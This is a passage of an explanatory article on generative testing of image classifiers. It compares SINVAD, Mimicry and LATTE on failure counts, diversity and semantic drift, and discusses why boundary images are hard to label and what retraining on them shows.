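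The evidence is a plotted curve for one pair of MNIST digits. Kang and colleagues repeat the finding in the 2024 journal version. A high success rate does not by itself indicate a defect in the classifier, because a 4 and a 9 really are similar, and the rate also depends on the autoencoder and the search settings. The rate is most useful for comparing versions of a classifier under identical settings, as in the label experiment.

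The success rate also doesn't measure how close an image is to the boundary. It counts targeted label changes, so a targeted error search could produce the same kind of statistic. Kang and colleagues showed an advantage over the ordinary test set, but did not show one over an error search. *Latent space* searches for failures can also locate faults. *Generating Latent Space Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks* describes one that groups failing images into clusters, each of which indicates a possible defect. The search found failures for every class of MNIST and of a traffic-sign collection, and detected faults that the researchers had planted in a network.

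### What change turns one answer into another

A misclassified image often differs from its seed in many ways unrelated to the error. Bisecting the path between the two images removes many of these differences, because it stops at the smallest change along it that still alters the label. The resulting frontier pair is easier to interpret, but it does not isolate a cause if several features changed together.

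Suppose closing the loop of a 5 lowers the margin by 0.40, changing its slant lowers it by 0.15, and thickening its strokes lowers it by 0.10. The original margin is 0.60:

| Loop closed | Slant changed | Strokes thickened | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.60 | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.20 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.05 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | −0.05 | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.10 | 5 |
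| No | Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 5 |

If a search changes the three features one at a time, with stroke thickness last, the final two images differ only in thickness. A tester might conclude that the classifier confuses thick 5s with 6s, although thickness has the smallest effect of the three. The label changes only when all three features have changed, and undoing any one of them restores the original label. On a latent path, the features change together, so the last two images would differ slightly in all three and give even less indication of which matters most.

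To separate the effects, the tester has to undo each feature change on its own and classify the image again. Covering every combination of three features takes eight images. The generator must be able to change one feature without changing the others, which StyleGAN can only partly do.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, in *Linking in Style*, measured how features change across a boundary. They used linear regression to translate the activity in a classifier's second-to-last layer into StyleGAN-XL codes. They then adjusted this activity in small steps to raise the classifier's score for another class, and generated images along the way. Another network, trained on five hand-labelled images per class, divided each picture of a dog into parts such as ears, eyes and legs. They measured the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each of nine parts, giving 45 values per image.

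People could hardly see any difference between the two images on either side of the boundary, even though the classifier's confidence jumped. Measurements showed more of what changed along the path from one breed to another. From a pug to a Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily, while brightness levelled off after the boundary. From a border collie to a Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary.

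Several features therefore changed together, and the measurements alone can't show which of them changed the classifier's output. In separate experiments, Wehrheim and colleagues changed one unit of the classifier's layer at a time. Changing some of these units altered both a recognisable feature, such as colour or snout length, and the predicted class. This is closer to a causal test, but one unit may also represent several features. All the pictures came from the generator, so the results may not hold for real photographs.

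Patterns across many images can suggest an explanation that a single pair can't. Kang and colleagues used SINVAD to search for images of house numbers on which two classifiers disagreed. They suggest that if many of these images had grey backgrounds, a tester could suspect that one classifier has trouble with grey. They call their examples far from conclusive, and a tester would still have to test this explanation by changing only the background.

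### How many failures the tools find

Duan and colleagues compared LATTE, which takes one fixed step from a seed towards each of many images of other classes, with SINVAD and Mimicry. All three used the same 100 correctly classified seeds and the same budget. These are the average numbers of images with a changed label over ten runs:

| Dataset | Classifier | Test accuracy | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
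|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 99.04% | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 98.67% | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 89.43% | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 88.31% | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 74.22% | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 76.19% | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE found between 9% and 29% more failures than Mimicry, and between 6.5 and 9.6 times as many as SINVAD. It found at least one failure for every seed, while Mimicry did so for 98 or 99% of seeds and SINVAD for 29 to 44%. LATTE was also the fastest, taking 8.7 seconds for LeNet-4, compared with 11.8 for SINVAD and 38.3 for Mimicry. On ImageNet, it was about four times as fast as Mimicry.

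Duan and colleagues measured diversity by counting how many different wrong labels each seed produced. LATTE had the highest average throughout, partly because it is designed to move each seed towards all the other classes, while Mimicry concentrates on the classifier's second choice.

LATTE's images also had the lowest average semantic drift, which is the distance from the seed as measured by a general vision network. On ImageNet, the average drift was 0.066 for LATTE, 0.093 for SINVAD and 0.114 for Mimicry. Individual images varied by about 0.05 around these averages, so the ranking does not hold for many of them.

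The main objection is that LATTE moves each seed 30% of the way towards another class and then counts every changed label as a failure, although nobody checked which class people see in these images.

Duan and colleagues reply that a changed label still shows that the classifier is too sensitive, because the image stayed close to the seed. They point out that earlier studies counted failures in the same way, and that LATTE's short steps, its autoencoder and the low drift all limit changes in meaning.

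This defence holds only if low drift means that the correct label has not changed, which the study does not test. The study also gives no drift values for pairs of ordinary images from different classes, so readers have no baseline for judging whether 0.066 is small.

Human labels could reverse the ranking of LATTE and Mimicry. On LeNet-4, LATTE stays ahead only if its failures keep the source class at least 82% as often as Mimicry's do. If people still saw the source class in 80% of Mimicry's failures but only 65% of LATTE's, Mimicry would lead with about 1,961 such failures to LATTE's 1,938.

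Duan and colleagues also tested pairs of classifiers and counted the images on which the two disagreed. This avoids part of the objection, because if an image has a single correct label, at least one classifier must be wrong, whatever the seed was. LATTE found 2,756 disagreements between LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 among 10,000 images, while SINVAD found 264 and CIT4DNN, a tool that systematically combines latent features, found 718. LATTE's disagreements also covered more pairs of classes, even in samples with equal numbers of failures. But an image halfway between a 5 and a 6 may have no single correct label, so a disagreement may not be an error.

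### Failure counts do not estimate error rates

Even if every failure were a real error, the counts would not show how often a classifier fails in use. According to their accuracies, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 mislabel 0.96% and 1.33% of the MNIST test images, so they can disagree on at most 2.3% of them. They disagreed on 27.6% of LATTE's images because the tool searched where disagreements are common.

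For each dataset, LATTE found more failures in the more accurate of the two classifiers. The differences on MNIST and ImageNet are small compared with the variation between runs, but on CIFAR-10 the more accurate VGG16 had 711 more failures than ResNet18. Either accuracy and stability are different qualities, or the failure count includes too many label changes that are not errors.

Coverage measures, which count how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests exercises, have a similar weakness. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that existing ones cannot distinguish valid from invalid images, so a tester who tries to raise coverage may collect more invalid tests.

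### Why failures and ties rank tools differently

LATTE beats Mimicry on the number of failures, while Mimicry beats SINVAD on boundary distance, the distance from an even split of confidence between two classes. These measures reward different images. For a classifier with only two classes:

| Confidence in source class | Confidence in target class | Counts as a failure | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
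| 0.51 | 0.49 | No | 0.014 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.636 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | No | 0.636 |

A tool would score almost perfectly on boundary distance but find no failures if all its images got a confidence of 0.51 for the correct class and 0.49 for another. If those confidences were always 0.05 and 0.95, every image would be a failure, but none would be near the boundary. Mimicry accepts near-ties on either side of the boundary, so some of its best results don't count as failures. It also uses many classifications to improve one image, while every image from LATTE is a new attempt.

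Duan and colleagues measured entropy on MNIST but did not measure LATTE's boundary distance. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its confidence over several classes, and it was higher for LATTE than for the other two tools. This does not show that LATTE comes closer to the boundary, because entropy can be higher when the margin is larger. An exact tie between two classes, with no confidence in any others, has an entropy of 0.69. Confidences of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 have an entropy of 1.00, although the margin is 0.30.

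The choice of measure should depend on the tester's question. A tester who needs many candidate failures for people to check has good reason to try LATTE first. A count of failures is of little use to someone who wants to know where a classifier's answer changes. A tester can also combine the two kinds of search effectively by bisecting between a seed and any failure that an error search has found.

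### Retraining and failures in use

There is little evidence that training on boundary images improves a classifier, or that the images predict the errors it will make in use, though either benefit would make them more valuable.

The most direct evidence on retraining comes from driving. Biagiola and Tonella put an autopilot into the states from which the network had failed to recover. The autopilot has access to the track layout and the car's exact position, so it could supply the correct steering angle for every camera image. They added these labelled images to the original training data and retrained the network from scratch. On separate tracks, the retrained networks succeeded up to three times as often on average as the original ones.

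This is a substantial improvement, measured on roads that the search had not used. But the original data came from three laps by an autopilot and probably contained few examples of a car recovering from a bad position, so other difficult states might have helped too. The threefold figure compares the retrained networks with the originals, so it does not show that states at the boundary are better training material than ordinary failures.

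*Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (2019) proposes retraining an image classifier with extra images generated near its decision boundary. A penalty in the generator's training pushes the images towards that boundary. The aim is to make the classifier resist adversarial attacks, but a classifier that withstands these small, calculated disturbances does not necessarily make fewer mistakes on new photographs.

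Images also have no equivalent of the autopilot to supply the correct labels that training needs, and people often disagree about how to label boundary images. If a tester labels every image with its seed's class, some 6s generated from 5s will enter the training data labeled as 5s. That would repeat the fault Kang and colleagues deliberately introduced when they mixed the labels of 0s and 1s.

The main experiments with DeepJanus, SINVAD, Mimicry 2025 and LATTE did not include retraining or compare the generated failures with errors on images collected later from real use. SINVAD's label experiment comes closest because it detected a known fault, but the researchers had planted it. A useful test would retrain copies of one classifier, each on the same number of human-labelled boundary images, ordinary failures or random generated images, and then compare their errors on newly collected photographs.
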